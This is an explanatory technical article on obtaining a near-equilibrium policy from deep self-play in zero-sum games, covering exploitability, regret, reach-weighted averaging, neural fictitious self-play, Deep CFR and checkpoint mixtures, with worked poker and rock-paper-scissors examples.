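# Getting one near-equilibrium network out of deep self-play: averaging, checkpoint mixtures, distillation and populations

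## Why the guarantee belongs to an average, and what that average is

Self-play trains a program for a competitive game by having it play against copies of itself, or against a second program that learns alongside it. Training changes the program's policy step by step. A policy, called a strategy in older texts, gives the probability of each action in each situation the player can distinguish, and is now usually a neural network. Mathematicians have known since the early 1950s that in two-player games with exactly opposed interests, some forms of self-play lead towards play that no opponent can beat on average.

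Those theorems cover the average of all the policies that came up during training, but developers usually deploy only the last network. *GARIP* (2026), a preprint on a new self-play method, describes this as the usual practice in multi-agent deep reinforcement learning, with no average taken over time. A developer who wants a single network with the guarantee needs a further step, and it is surprisingly easy to take the wrong average in that step.

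### Equilibrium and exploitability

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's winnings are the other's losses. When player 1 follows policy $x$ and player 2 follows policy $y$, player 1's expected payoff is $u(x,y)$ and player 2's is $-u(x,y)$. Many such games, including poker, last several moves and hide some information from each player. An information state is everything a player has seen and done so far in the game. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues use the opening of a poker hand as an example in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*. The first player to act knows her own cards but not her opponent's, so all the deals that give her the same hand form one information state, and her policy must treat them alike.

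A best response to a fixed opponent is a policy that scores highest against that opponent. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies, each of which is a best response to the other. In an ε-equilibrium, neither player could gain more than ε by switching policies. Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that an equilibrium exists and that the game has a value, $v$. Player 1 earns at least $v$ on average by playing an equilibrium policy, whatever the opponent does, and player 2 can likewise hold player 1 to at most $v$. This guarantee is why people want equilibrium policies for unknown opponents, even though such a policy may win less against a weak player than a best response to that player would.

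Exploitability is the distance from that ideal: how far a policy's payoff against a best response falls below the value of the game. For the two players it is

$$e_1(x)=v-\min_{y}u(x,y),\qquad e_2(y)=\max_{x}u(x,y)-v.$$

Published figures need some care, because papers combine these two numbers differently. Brown, Lerer and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, add them up, and mention in a footnote that some earlier papers average them. *OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes the standard software library for this research, defines both versions: NashConv is the sum over players, and exploitability is NashConv divided by the number of players. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, also halve the sum, and give the halved figure a handy reading. It is what a worst-case opponent earns per game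 by playing half the games in each seat. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (2021), a report on reproducing published results, settles on the halved figure because the original papers use either one, sometimes in thousandths of a blind (the forced bet that opens a poker hand) per hand. So a summed exploitability of 0.10 and a halved exploitability of 0.05 can describe the same pair of policies. Theorists often call the sum the duality gap. It has one practical advantage, which is that $v$ cancels:

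$$e_1(x)+e_2(y)=\max_{x'}u(x',y)-\min_{y'}u(x,y').$$

Two best-response calculations are enough, and nobody has to know the value of the game.

### Self-play that goes in circles

In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie, the value is 0 and the equilibrium policy plays each action a third of the time. Suppose training starts with a policy that always plays rock, and each new policy is a best response to the one before. The second policy always plays paper, the third always plays scissors, and the fourth always plays rock again. Each policy beats its predecessor in every game, but the program never gets better. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) identifies the assumption that fails here as transitivity, which means that a policy that beats its immediate predecessor also beats all the earlier ones.

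Whenever training stops, the last policy always plays the same action, so a best response wins every game. Its exploitability is 1 per game, the maximum in this game. The average policy over any whole number of cycles plays each action a third of the time and has an exploitability of 0. If training stops mid-cycle, say after 100 iterations, the average contains rock 34 times and the other two actions 33 times each, and the best response, always playing paper, earns 0.01 per game against it.

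Learning methods that change the policy gradually, rather than jumping from one pure action to the next, also circle. *Actor-Critic Policy Optimization in Partially Observable Multiagent Environments* (2018) traces two such methods in rock-paper-scissors, one from evolutionary game theory and one based on policy gradients (small steps in the direction that raises the player's payoff). Both orbit the equilibrium, while their time averages converge to it. *Last-iterate Convergence in Extensive-Form Games* (2021) contains a similar result for counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), the standard algorithm for solving poker games. When both players start from the same lopsided policy in rock-paper-scissors, their policies never settle down, but the average still converges to one third on each action. Some newer training rules make the last network itself converge, but the classic ones do not.

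Averaging does not repair every cycle. If a win with rock scores 2 points instead of 1, the best responses stay the same, so training runs through the same cycle and the average again plays each action a third of the time. But the equilibrium now plays paper half the time and rock and scissors a quarter each. An opponent who always plays rock gains an average of 1/3 point per game against the uniform average, however long training lasts. In the symmetric game, the average was right because the cycle happened to match the equilibrium. A guarantee that holds in every game needs low regret.

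### From low regret to a near-equilibrium

Regret is how much more a player would have earned in training by playing the best single fixed strategy throughout, against the same sequence of opponents. Let $x_t$ and $y_t$ be the two players' policies at iteration $t$, out of $T$ iterations. Per iteration, the regrets are

$$R_1=\max_{x}\frac1T\sum_{t}u(x,y_t)-\frac1T\sum_{t}u(x_t,y_t),$$

$$R_2=\frac1T\sum_{t}u(x_t,y_t)-\min_{y}\frac1T\sum_{t}u(x_t,y).$$

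In the modified rock-paper-scissors game, two players who cycle through the moves in step tie every game and earn nothing. Each would have earned 1/3 per game by always playing rock, so each has a regret of 1/3 per game, and more training does not reduce it.

The theorem that connects regret to equilibrium is old and short. Zinkevich and colleagues state it as a well-known fact: if both players' average regret is at most ε, their average strategies form a 2ε-equilibrium. For the proof, let $\bar x$ be the average strategy of player 1, which means drawing one of the $T$ iterations at random before the game and playing that iteration's policy to the end. Let $\bar y$ be the same for player 2. A player who uses a fixed $x$ against $\bar y$ meets each $y_t$ with probability $1/T$, so $u(x,\bar y)$ is exactly $\frac1T\sum_t u(x,y_t)$. The same holds with the roles reversed. Now add the two regrets.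 The term for what the players actually earned appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, and drops out:

$$R_1+R_2=\max_{x}u(x,\bar y)-\min_{y}u(\bar x,y)\le 2\varepsilon.$$

The payoff $u(\bar x,\bar y)$ lies between the maximum and the minimum, so neither player can gain more than 2ε by deviating from $(\bar x,\bar y)$.

The middle expression is the summed exploitability of the two averages. The proof therefore gives slightly more than the theorem states, since this sum *equals* the sum of the regrets, and half of it is at most ε. The cancellation depends on the game being zero-sum. For games with more players, or with interests that are only partly opposed, the lecture notes of MIT's *Topics in Multiagent Learning* (2023) give the weaker result that low regret leads to a coarse correlated equilibrium. That is a property of how all the players behaved jointly over training,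 and it does not carry over to each player's average taken separately.

The last policy $x_T$ enters the argument only as one term among $T$. Replacing it with any other policy, even the worst in the game, changes the summed exploitability of the averages by at most the range of payoffs divided by $T$. After a million iterations, that is at most a millionth of the range. This proof therefore can't give a bound on the last network, and anyone who wants one has to use some other property of the training method.

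### Fictitious play and counterfactual regret minimization

Fictitious play, which Brown proposed in 1951, is the oldest procedure of this kind. In every round, each player plays a best response to the average of everything the opponent has played so far. Robinson proved in the same year that the averages approach equilibrium in zero-sum games, and Karlin conjectured in 1959 that their summed exploitability shrinks like $1/\sqrt t$ after $t$ rounds. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, refuted this even for players who have no freedom in how they break ties, with a ten-action game in which the rate is only $t^{-1/3}$. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, then constructed, for every whole number $k\ge 2$, a game with $(k+1)^2-5$ actions per player in which the rate is $t^{-1/k}$. They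 start from ordinary rock-paper-scissors, where fictitious play does achieve $1/\sqrt t$. There, the players repeat each action in longer and longer runs, of $3q+5$, $3q+6$ and $3q+7$ rounds in cycle $q$. With those run lengths, the summed exploitability of the average works out to roughly 0.01 after ten thousand rounds, while the current policy is still a single action that a best response beats every time.

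*Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (2026) proves that in some games with many equilibria, even the average strategy keeps moving forever, whatever the tie-breaking rule. The guarantee still holds because the average gets arbitrarily close to the set of equilibria. Continued change late in training is therefore poor evidence that a policy is highly exploitable.

CFR, which Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007, goes after regret directly. A game with many moves has far too many complete plans for anyone to track the regret of each, so the algorithm splits the total into one piece per information state. At each information state it keeps a running total for every action: how much better that action would have done than the current policy did. It weights each entry by the probability that chance and the opponent would have brought the game to this point if the player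 had been trying to get there. The next policy then chooses actions in proportion to their positive totals. With totals of 3, 1 and −2, for instance, the probabilities are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. (If no total is positive, the policy picks at random.) Zinkevich and colleagues show that a player's overall regret is at most the sum of the positive pieces, and that it falls as

$$R_i\le\frac{\Delta\,|\mathcal I_i|\,\sqrt{|A|}}{\sqrt T},$$

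where $\Delta$ is the range of payoffs, $|\mathcal I_i|$ the player's number of information states and $|A|$ the largest number of actions at any of them. By the theorem above, the average strategy then converges to an equilibrium. The policies of the single iterations are another matter. Steinberger (2019), in *Single Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, notes that in the original algorithm they typically do not converge, while in a faster variant called CFR+ they often do, though without any guarantee.

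Bounds of this sort can be very loose. Zinkevich and colleagues ran a sampled version of CFR on a simplified form of two-player limit Texas hold'em with about 1.65 trillion game states and 57 million information states. After 2 billion iterations, the average strategy lost 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand, averaged over the two seats, to a best response within the simplified game. A player who always folds loses 750 thousandths. With the same numbers, the general bound on regret is about a thousand times the entire range of payoffs, so it rules nothing out. They derive a tighter bound for poker, but in general we know from the theorem only which policy will become hard to exploit, and we have to measure how hard it is to exploit at any given point.

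### The average in a game with several moves

The definition of the average strategy, drawing one iteration before the game and playing its policy to the end, works in any game. In rock-paper-scissors it comes to the same thing as averaging the action probabilities, because each player moves only once. With several moves it does not. The single policy that behaves like the draw is

$$\bar\sigma(I,a)=\frac{\sum_{t}\pi_t(I)\,\sigma_t(I,a)}{\sum_{t}\pi_t(I)}.$$

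Here $\sigma_t(I,a)$ is the probability that the policy of iteration $t$ gives to action $a$ at information state $I$, and $\pi_t(I)$ is its reach probability, the probability that the player's own choices under that policy lead to $I$. The opponent's choices and the luck of the cards have no part in $\pi_t(I)$. (CFR's regret totals use the complementary weight, with chance and the opponent in and the player's own choices out. It is easy to mix the two up.)

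A small example shows how much the averaging weights matter. Player 1 can stop immediately for a payoff of 0 or enter a round of matching pennies. In that round, both players pick heads or tails, and player 1 wins 1 if the picks match and loses 1 if they differ. The value of the whole game is 0. Training has produced two checkpoints (saved copies of the network). Checkpoint A enters with probability 0.8 and then plays heads with probability 0.4. Checkpoint B enters with probability 0.2 and then plays heads with probability 0.9. The last column below gives exploitability for player 1 only, in units of the stake.

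| Policy | Enters | Heads, once in | Loss to a best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint A | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Checkpoint B | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.16 |
| Probabilities averaged state by state | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| Reach-weighted average | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

Against A, the opponent picks heads and wins 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average whenever A enters, which makes 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 per game. Against B, the opponent picks tails and wins 0.8 whenever B enters, which makes 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 again. At the first decision both ways of averaging give 0.5, since each checkpoint is certain to face that decision. They part at the second. The plain mean of 0.4 and 0.9 is 0.65, and the resulting policy loses 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, hardly an improvement on either checkpoint alone. The reach-weighted average is

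$$\frac{0.8\times0.4+0.2\times0.9}{0.8+0.2}=0.50,$$

and that policy cannot lose.

The opponent's view of the game shows why the weights are right. Suppose player 1 tosses a fair coin before the game to choose between A and B. An opponent who sees player 1 enter can infer that it is A with probability 0.8, because A enters four times as often as B. Weighting the checkpoints by these probabilities, the opponent expects heads exactly half the time. The plain mean is wrong because it treats the two checkpoints as equally likely even after player 1 has entered. A program that tosses the coin again at every move makes the same error. It enters half the time and then plays heads with probability 0.65, so the coin must be tossed only once per game.

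Kuhn proved in 1953 that such a single policy exists whenever players have perfect recall, meaning that they never forget what they saw or did. For any random choice among complete plans, there is a policy that randomizes move by move and produces the same distribution over outcomes whatever the opponent does. *Lecture 13* (Sakos, 2025) gives a full proof, and *Fictitious Self-Play in Extensive-Form Games* (Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver, 2015) uses a version for mixing two policies to extend fictitious play to games with many moves.

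With perfect recall, exactly one sequence of the player's own choices leads to any information state. The probability of such a sequence under the average strategy $\bar\sigma$ is the product of the probabilities $\bar\sigma$ gives to its actions. In this product, the numerator at each decision, $\sum_t\pi_t(I)\sigma_t(I,a)$, equals the denominator at the player's next decision, because the reach probability there is $\pi_t(I)\sigma_t(I,a)$. Everything cancels except the last numerator and the first denominator, which is $T$. The result is the mean over iterations of the probability of the whole sequence, which is also its probability under the random draw. The 2ε bound therefore applies to $\bar\sigma$ unchanged.

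The argument still holds when iterations are weighted unequally. Linear CFR, a faster variant, weights iteration $t$ by $t$, so the poor early policies soon have little effect on the average. The weight then appears in both sums of the formula, and the draw picks each iteration with probability proportional to its weight.

The perfect recall condition matters, though. Suppose a player picks left or right twice, and by the second pick has forgotten the first. The player wins 1 if the two picks agree and the opponent fails to guess which side it was, and loses 1 otherwise. If the player tosses a coin before the game to choose between "left both times" and "right both times", it wins half its games, for an average payoff of 0. Policies that randomize separately at each pick do worse. The best of them tosses a coin at each pick, wins a quarter of its games and loses 0.5 per game on average. A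 network that reads only the most recent part of a long game has a similar limitation, so a mixture of several such networks can be strictly better than any one of them.

With perfect recall, the formula is exact, and the difficulty is keeping track of its two sums. A table can store both for every information state and update them after each iteration, but a neural network has no such table. Steinberger points out that a player who draws one stored network at the start and keeps it for the whole game gets the reach weights without having to compute them, since each network arrives at an information state just as often as its own choices lead there. This requires storing all the networks. Deep CFR (Brown et al.) instead trains a second network to approximate $\bar\sigma$, which gives a single policy but introduces some approximation error.

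Averaging the networks' weights is a different operation again, because a network's output probabilities are not a linear function of its weights. Neither the regret theorem nor Kuhn's theorem covers the resulting policy. If each probability in the example were a logistic function of a single weight, the averaged weights would give a policy that enters half the time, plays heads with probability about 0.71 and loses about 0.21, which is more than either checkpoint loses.

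### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a zero-sum game of this kind for training language models on questions that people cannot easily check for themselves. Two agents see the same question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A judge, who is a human or a model trained to predict what a human would decide, reads the exchange and picks the winner. Each agent tries to maximize its own probability of winning. Irving and his co-authors hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie, that both agents therefore argue truthfully at equilibrium, and that self-play can find an approximate equilibrium. They also warn that agents might learn to be honest, forget how to defend themselves against dishonesty, and then lose to the next dishonest variant, which is the rock-paper-scissors cycle with arguments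 for moves. Deployment requires only the answer, so nobody needs to run the debate. If the answer is treated as a single move, every training iteration is certain to reach the point where it is given. The average strategy's answers there are therefore the plain mean of the answers given over the whole of training, while the last network gives whichever answer it favoured when training stopped.

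## Training a second network to imitate the average

In a large game, a table of the two sums that define the average strategy is too big to store. The usual substitute is an average-policy network, a separate network trained by supervised learning on records of what the player did during self-play. Developers deploy this network and discard the ones that generated the records. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (Heinrich and Silver, 2016) combined this idea with fictitious play in a method called neural fictitious self-play (NFSP). Brown and colleagues (2019) combined it with CFR in Deep CFR.

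### Why imitation gives the right average

Supervised learning applies the reach weights without calculating the probability that each past policy arrives at each information state. Suppose checkpoints A and B from the matching-pennies example each play 1,000 games. A enters the second round 800 times and plays heads there 320 times. B enters it 200 times and plays heads 180 times. The pooled records contain 1,000 second-round decisions, 500 of them heads, so a network that reproduces the recorded frequencies plays heads half the time. This equals the reach-weighted average because A reached the decision four times as often as B and therefore contributed four times as many records.

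In general, let every iteration play the same number of complete games. Records of action $a$ at information state $I$ then come from iteration $t$ in proportion to $w_t(I)\,\pi_t(I)\,\sigma_t(I,a)$, where $w_t(I)$ is the contribution of chance and the opponent to reaching $I$. The share of $a$ among all records at $I$ is

$$\frac{\sum_t w_t(I)\,\pi_t(I)\,\sigma_t(I,a)}{\sum_t w_t(I)\,\pi_t(I)}.$$

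If $w_t(I)$ is the same in every iteration, it cancels, and the formula for the average strategy remains.

The training loss has to make the network match these shares. The standard choice for a classifier is the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the recorded action. Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Solving Large-Scale Extensive-Form Network Security Games via Neural Fictitious Self-Play*, derive it from the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The divergence between the true average behaviour and the network's output is the expected log loss on sampled actions plus a term that doesn't depend on the network, so a network that minimizes the loss at $I$ also matches the average there. Squared error on stored probability vectors is minimized by the same output, because the mean minimizes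 squared error.

The condition on $w_t(I)$ is easy to overlook. Suppose the opponent can cancel the round after player 1 enters, for a payoff of 0, and did so three times in four when B entered but never when A did. The records now contain 800 second-round decisions by A and only 50 by B, with heads in 365 of the 850. The network learns to play heads with probability 0.43, and since it still enters half the time, it loses about 0.07 per game to a best response. Even a network that imitates these records perfectly learns the wrong policy, because the opponent's behaviour changed between iterations.

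### Neural fictitious self-play

Each player in NFSP has two networks. The best-response network estimates the payoff of every available action, assuming good play afterwards. It uses Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method that moves each estimate towards the reward just received plus the best estimate at the next decision. Its policy takes the action with the highest estimate, except for a small share of random moves for exploration. The average-policy network outputs action probabilities and learns only by imitation.

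Before each game, a player selects the best-response network with probability $\eta=0.1$ and the average-policy network otherwise. The selected network plays the whole game, so the records keep the right reach weights. Every move goes into a memory of recent experience, from which the best-response network learns. If the best-response network played, the program also stores each information state and the chosen action in a second memory, from which the average-policy network learns. Both networks keep updating during play.

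The mixing parameter $\eta$ sets how often each player uses its newest best response instead of its average policy. Fictitious play needs best responses to the opponent's average, but if everyone always played the average policy, nobody would generate best-response actions for the average-policy network to imitate. With $\eta=0.1$, each player trains against an opponent who plays the average in 90% of games and its newest best response in the rest. Heinrich and Silver justify the mixture with a variant of fictitious play in which players respond to a short-term forecast of the opponent's average, since the average moves toward the newest best response.

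The opponents in NFSP also change over time, so $w_t(I)$ is not constant and the cancellation is only approximate. The average moves more slowly as training goes on, so the later records should be nearly consistent with each other.

The second memory has a fixed size, and the choice of which records to discard when it is full matters a great deal. NFSP uses reservoir sampling. Once a memory with room for $N$ records is full, the program admits the $n$-th record with probability $N/n$, replacing a randomly chosen old one. Every record so far therefore has the same chance of being in the memory. In the Leduc experiments below, the memory held 2 million records, so after 20 million, any given record would have had a one in ten chance of being there, whether it came from early or late in training.

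A sliding window keeps only the newest records, so it gives an average over recent policies instead. In rock-paper-scissors, fictitious play repeats each action in longer and longer runs, and once a run is longer than the window, the window contains only that action. When Heinrich and Silver replaced the reservoir with a sliding window, training diverged.

They ran these tests in Leduc hold'em, a small poker game with six cards and two betting rounds. NFSP reached an exploitability of 0.06 in the game's payoff units, about what exact fictitious play achieves after 1,000 passes through the full game tree. Raising $\eta$ to 0.5 made progress level off early. They also tried $\eta=1$, in which the best-response network plays every game and the average-policy network only learns to imitate it. This amounts to running DQN, a common reinforcement-learning method for single-player problems, and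 separately averaging its policy. Neither DQN's own policy nor its average approached equilibrium, even with the best settings they tried. The guarantee holds only if regret is low, so just adding an imitation network to an existing self-play run doesn't secure it.

In limit Texas hold'em, Heinrich and Silver measured only results against other programs. The average policy lost about 50 thousandths of a big blind per hand to SmooCT, one of the three best programs of the 2014 computer poker competition. A version that always took the average-policy network's most probable action lost only about 20. They used this deterministic version against the other two programs. It may well play better against those opponents, but it is a different policy from the average and would, for example, play the same move every time in rock-paper-scissors, so the equilibrium guarantee doesn't apply to it.

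### Deep CFR

Deep CFR replaces CFR's table of regrets with a value network for each player. Given an information state, the network estimates how much better each action would have done than the policies played so far. Regret matching turns these estimates into the next policy by picking actions in proportion to their positive regrets. If no estimate is positive, the program takes the action with the highest estimate. The usual rule, picking at random, gave about 50% higher final exploitability.

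The training data come from partial walks through the game tree, using external sampling. When player 1 is being updated, the walk follows every action at player 1's decisions, but samples one action at each of player 2's decisions and one outcome for each chance event. Suppose that at some decision the walk returns −1 for folding, 0.5 for calling and 2 for raising, and the current policy plays them with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The policy's expected payoff is 0.95, which the program subtracts from each action's payoff to record −1.95, −0.45 and 1.05. It then trains a fresh value network on all the old and new records in memory. The network learns roughly an average of the records, whereas CFR uses a sum. The average can replace the sum because the two are proportional at a given information state, and regret matching depends only on the ratios between regrets.

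The same walks fill the strategy memory. Whenever a walk for player 1 reaches one of player 2's decisions, the program stores player 2's full probability vector for that decision and the iteration number $t$. At the end of the run, the program trains a policy network on these records with squared error, weighting each record by $t$ as in linear CFR. Brown and colleagues return this network as the result and no longer need the value networks.

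External sampling also satisfies the condition on $w_t(I)$. The walk samples player 2's actions from player 2's current policy, so it records each information set $I$ in proportion to the reach probability $\pi_t(I)$. Player 1's choices don't affect the weights because the walk follows all of them, and the chance probabilities are the same in every iteration. The expected contents of the strategy memory therefore match the linearly weighted average exactly.

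Deep CFR's policy network, unlike NFSP's, has no effect on the self-play run, so a bad one can be thrown away and trained again from the same memory. NFSP's average-policy network plays most of the training games. When it imitates the average badly, the opponent learns a best response to the wrong policy, and the error gets into later training data.

### Where error enters

If the policy network matched the average strategies exactly, its summed exploitability would equal the sum of the two players' regrets. With imperfect imitation,

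$$\text{exploitability of the networks}=R_1+R_2+\text{imitation gap},$$

where the gap is whatever the pair of networks loses, or conceivably gains, relative to the exact averages. (With weighted averages, the regrets carry the same weights.)

Some of the gap comes from finite memory. NFSP stores single actions, so if an action's true probability at an information state is 0.5, its share of 25 independent records has a standard error of 0.1. Deep CFR stores whole probability vectors, which removes the randomness of the action draw, but which iterations the records come from is still random. In large games, most information states have no records. The flop hold'em game in the Deep CFR experiments has over a billion information states, and the strategy memory holds up to 40 million entries. At most about 4% of information states can appear in it, and the network has to generalize from similar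 states for the rest.

Rarely visited states have little influence on the loss. This does little harm if the player's own average strategy seldom reaches them, since the opponent cannot force the player to go there. But if they are rare because past opponents avoided them, a new opponent can steer the game there. Distillation has the same problem. NFSP is more exposed to it than Deep CFR because NFSP has few records of what to do after a bad move that its training opponents had stopped making, whereas Deep CFR's external sampling keeps following every action of the updating player.

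Limited network capacity matters too. Heinrich and Silver found that exploitability in Leduc fell steadily as they made the networks larger. Brown and colleagues, whose Deep CFR networks have 98,948 parameters each, found the same in flop hold'em up to a certain size. They used the same architecture for the value and policy networks, so their result doesn't show which of the two had been too small.

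Incomplete training has a similar effect. Brown and colleagues cut the number of gradient steps for the value network and found that Deep CFR converged just as fast, but to a higher exploitability. Heinrich and Silver tested the averaging step without networks. Exact fictitious play updates its average with a step of $1/t$, which weights all policies so far equally. They replaced this with a constant step, which is closer to what gradient descent does and favours recent policies, and exploitability appeared to level off instead of continuing to fall. With smaller constant steps, exploitability fell more slowly at first but ended lower.

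Finally, the training data can be poor. Xue and colleagues point out that NFSP's best-response network takes many games to get close to a best response, and its early mistakes all go into the average-policy network's training data. Weighting the data by iteration number reduces this problem, because with linear weights the first half of training accounts for only a quarter of the average.

### What Deep CFR's theorem covers

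Theorem 1 of Brown and colleagues bounds each player's regret. Per iteration, after $T$ iterations of $K$ walks each, it holds with probability at least $1-\rho$ that

$$R_i\le\left(1+\frac{\sqrt2}{\sqrt{\rho K}}\right)\frac{\Delta\,|\mathcal I_i|\sqrt{|A|}}{\sqrt T}+4\,|\mathcal I_i|\sqrt{|A|\,\Delta\,\epsilon_{\mathcal L}}.$$

The first term is the usual CFR bound with an extra factor for sampling, and it shrinks to zero as training continues. The second term remains, and it depends on $\epsilon_{\mathcal L}$, an upper limit on how far the value network's mean squared error on its memory exceeds the lowest error any function could achieve. A better value network therefore lowers the value that the regret bound approaches, which is consistent with the experiment on gradient steps.

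This bound does not include the policy network. It shows only that low regret makes the exact average strategy hard to exploit. The paper's introduction claims convergence to an approximate equilibrium, but that claim applies to the exact average, which Deep CFR never outputs. The bound would hold even for a run whose value networks fit perfectly but whose policy network had barely trained. Brown and colleagues acknowledge the extra error elsewhere in the paper, where they mention that storing all the value networks and drawing one per game would eliminate it.

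Their experiments also violate two of the theorem's conditions. The proof assumes that the value memories never fill up, and it covers only unweighted iterations, but the experiments continued after the memories were full and used linear weights. Reservoir sampling probably makes the full memories harmless. Exploitability kept falling after the reservoirs filled, whereas it began to rise at that point when Brown and colleagues used sliding windows instead.

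Even when the conditions hold, the bound is as loose as the one for CFR. For a player with half a billion information states and three actions, and payoffs scaled to a range of 1, the second term is below the maximum possible regret of 1 only if $\epsilon_{\mathcal L}$ is below about $10^{-19}$.

### Measured exploitability

The main test of Deep CFR, published in 2019, used flop hold'em, a version of two-player limit Texas hold'em that ends after the second betting round. The game has over $10^{12}$ states but is small enough for an exact best-response calculation. Deep CFR reached an exploitability of 37 thousandths of a big blind per game (mbb/g), and NFSP reached 47. Both figures are sums over the two players, so the per-player averages are 18.5 and 23.5. For comparison, the sum would be 1,500 mbb/g if both players always folded.

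The comparison looks fair, since NFSP used the same network architecture and its figure is the best from a search over training settings. Five runs of Deep CFR had a standard deviation of 2.25 mbb/g at iteration 450, so a gap of 10 mbb/g is unlikely to be due to chance. Deep CFR was about as exploitable as a conventional solution that sorted the game's decisions into 3.6 million groups by hand-designed features and treated each group as one decision. In full limit Texas hold'em, where the only comparison was head-to-head play, Deep CFR beat NFSP by 43 mbb/g and lost to the largest conventional solution by 11 mbb/g.

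The published numbers for Leduc are harder to compare. Heinrich and Silver describe exploitability as the average payoff of a best-response pair, which suggests they halved the sum of the two payoffs. But they also say that a value of 2δ gives at least a δ-equilibrium, which fits the unhalved sum better. Brown and colleagues got a much lower value from their own version of NFSP, which is definitely halved and, by coincidence, is also 37.

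| Game | Method and source | Reported exploitability | Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc | NFSP, Heinrich and Silver | 0.06 payoff units | unclear |
| Leduc | NFSP, Brown and colleagues | 37 mbb/g | halved |
| Flop hold'em | NFSP, Brown and colleagues | 47 mbb/g | summed |
| Flop hold'em | Deep CFR, Brown and colleagues | 37 mbb/g | summed |

All four figures combine regret with imitation error. Separating the two requires also measuring the exact average from the same run, as Steinberger did for Deep CFR using stored value networks.

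### Recent versions

Researchers still use both methods. The 2025 benchmark by Rudolph and colleagues compares NFSP, one of the older methods it includes, with training that needs no averaging. *BluffJAX* (2026), a benchmark of games with hidden information, includes variants of NFSP as well as Deep CFR with a separate policy network. Its Deep CFR runs are small, with 50 iterations of 100 walks and a memory of 100,000 entries.

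Much of the work since 2019 has tried to avoid external sampling, which requires a simulator that can return to a decision and try every action. A program that can only play games from start to finish samples one action at a time for both players. The opponent's sampled actions then affect how often an information state enters the strategy memory, so $w_t(I)$ varies again. In *DREAM*, a version of CFR for this setting, Steinberger, Lerer and Brown (2020) correct for this by dividing each record's weight by the probability that the opponent's sampled actions led there. The weights can become so large that a few records dominate the loss. If the opponent picks at random among three actions half the time, its least likely action may have a probability of only 1/6, and four such actions multiply a record's weight by 1,296. *DREAM* mostly avoids this problem by storing value networks instead of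 training a policy network.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) adapt faster variants of CFR to neural networks in *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization*. They train an average-policy network from a reservoir, weighting each record by the square of its iteration number, so the first half of training gets only an eighth of the nominal weight. To reduce variance, they omit the correction for sampling and describe the result as a weighted form of the average. But omitting the correction introduces extra weights that differ between information states. In general, no random draw of one iteration per game would therefore reproduce this policy, and the regret theorem does not cover it even if the network fits its data perfectly.

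Xu and colleagues compared methods on eight small benchmark games, with four runs per method. They plotted half the exploitability, which fell faster in most games with their method than with *DREAM* or a version of Deep CFR that samples one action at a time. It generally fell more slowly with NFSP than with the CFR-based methods.

*Robust Deep Monte Carlo Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (El Jaafari, 2025) reports an exploitability of 0.2386 in Leduc, down from 0.3703 for its baseline, and 0.0628 in the even smaller Kuhn poker. However, in the paper's analysis, the networks imitate the current regret-matching policy, so these figures are weak evidence about average-policy networks.

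For flop hold'em, Xu and colleagues played 20,000 matches against five rule-based programs with different styles instead of measuring exploitability. Their two variants won 11.6 and 11.3 chips on average, while *DREAM* lost 2.0 and the single-action version of Deep CFR lost 7.8. These results can't be compared with the 37 and 47 mbb/g from 2019, because none of the five programs adapts to its opponent, and a policy can beat all of them and still lose heavily to a best response.

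## Keeping old checkpoints and drawing one per game

A developer can avoid the imitation gap by not training a policy network. Deep CFR already produces a value network at every iteration, and each one determines a policy through regret matching. Single Deep CFR (SD-CFR), which Steinberger proposed in 2019, keeps all these networks as a checkpoint mixture, which is a set of saved networks with a weight for each. Before each game, the program draws one network, with weight $t$ for iteration $t$ as in linear CFR, and follows its policy until the game ends. Training is the same as in Deep CFR, but without the strategy memory and the policy network.

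With 300 saved networks, the last one plays about one game in 150, and the first 30 together play about 1% of games.

### Two ways to play the average

Only the drawn network has to run, so a move takes no more computation than with a single policy network. But the draw gives only actions, and an exact best-response calculation needs their probabilities under the average strategy. Steinberger's second method computes these probabilities from all the saved networks with the reach-weighted formula, putting the weight $t$ in both sums. Each network's reach probability is the product of the probabilities it gives to the player's own earlier actions. Computing the reach probabilities from scratch takes one pass through every network for each decision the player has made so far. In poker, this typically takes a few seconds on an ordinary processor. A program that follows the game from the start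 can store a running product for each network, so it needs only one pass per network at each decision. In the matching-pennies example, the products for checkpoints A and B are 0.8 and 0.2 once the player has entered. If the player then picks heads, they become 0.32 and 0.18.

Steinberger proves two theorems about these methods. One is that Deep CFR's strategy memory may misrepresent the average strategy even if every value network is perfect, so a policy network that fits the memory perfectly can still be wrong. For example, a policy that reaches some information state with probability 0.01 has at least a 37% chance of leaving no record of it in 100 walks. The theorem establishes that this error can occur, but not how large it is.

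The other theorem covers SD-CFR. If every value network is perfect, both methods reproduce linear CFR's average strategy exactly, so an opponent cannot tell from the play which one the program is using. Real value networks are never perfect, but the draw still plays exactly the average of the saved networks' policies, so the summed exploitability is $R_1+R_2$ with no imitation gap. A regret bound, such as the one Brown and colleagues prove for Deep CFR, therefore applies directly to the deployed player (with the same reservations about linear weights and full memories).

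### How much the policy network loses

Steinberger's experiments isolate the imitation gap because SD-CFR and Deep CFR share the same value networks in each run. The two methods differ only in whether the program plays the average of those networks directly or through a policy network.

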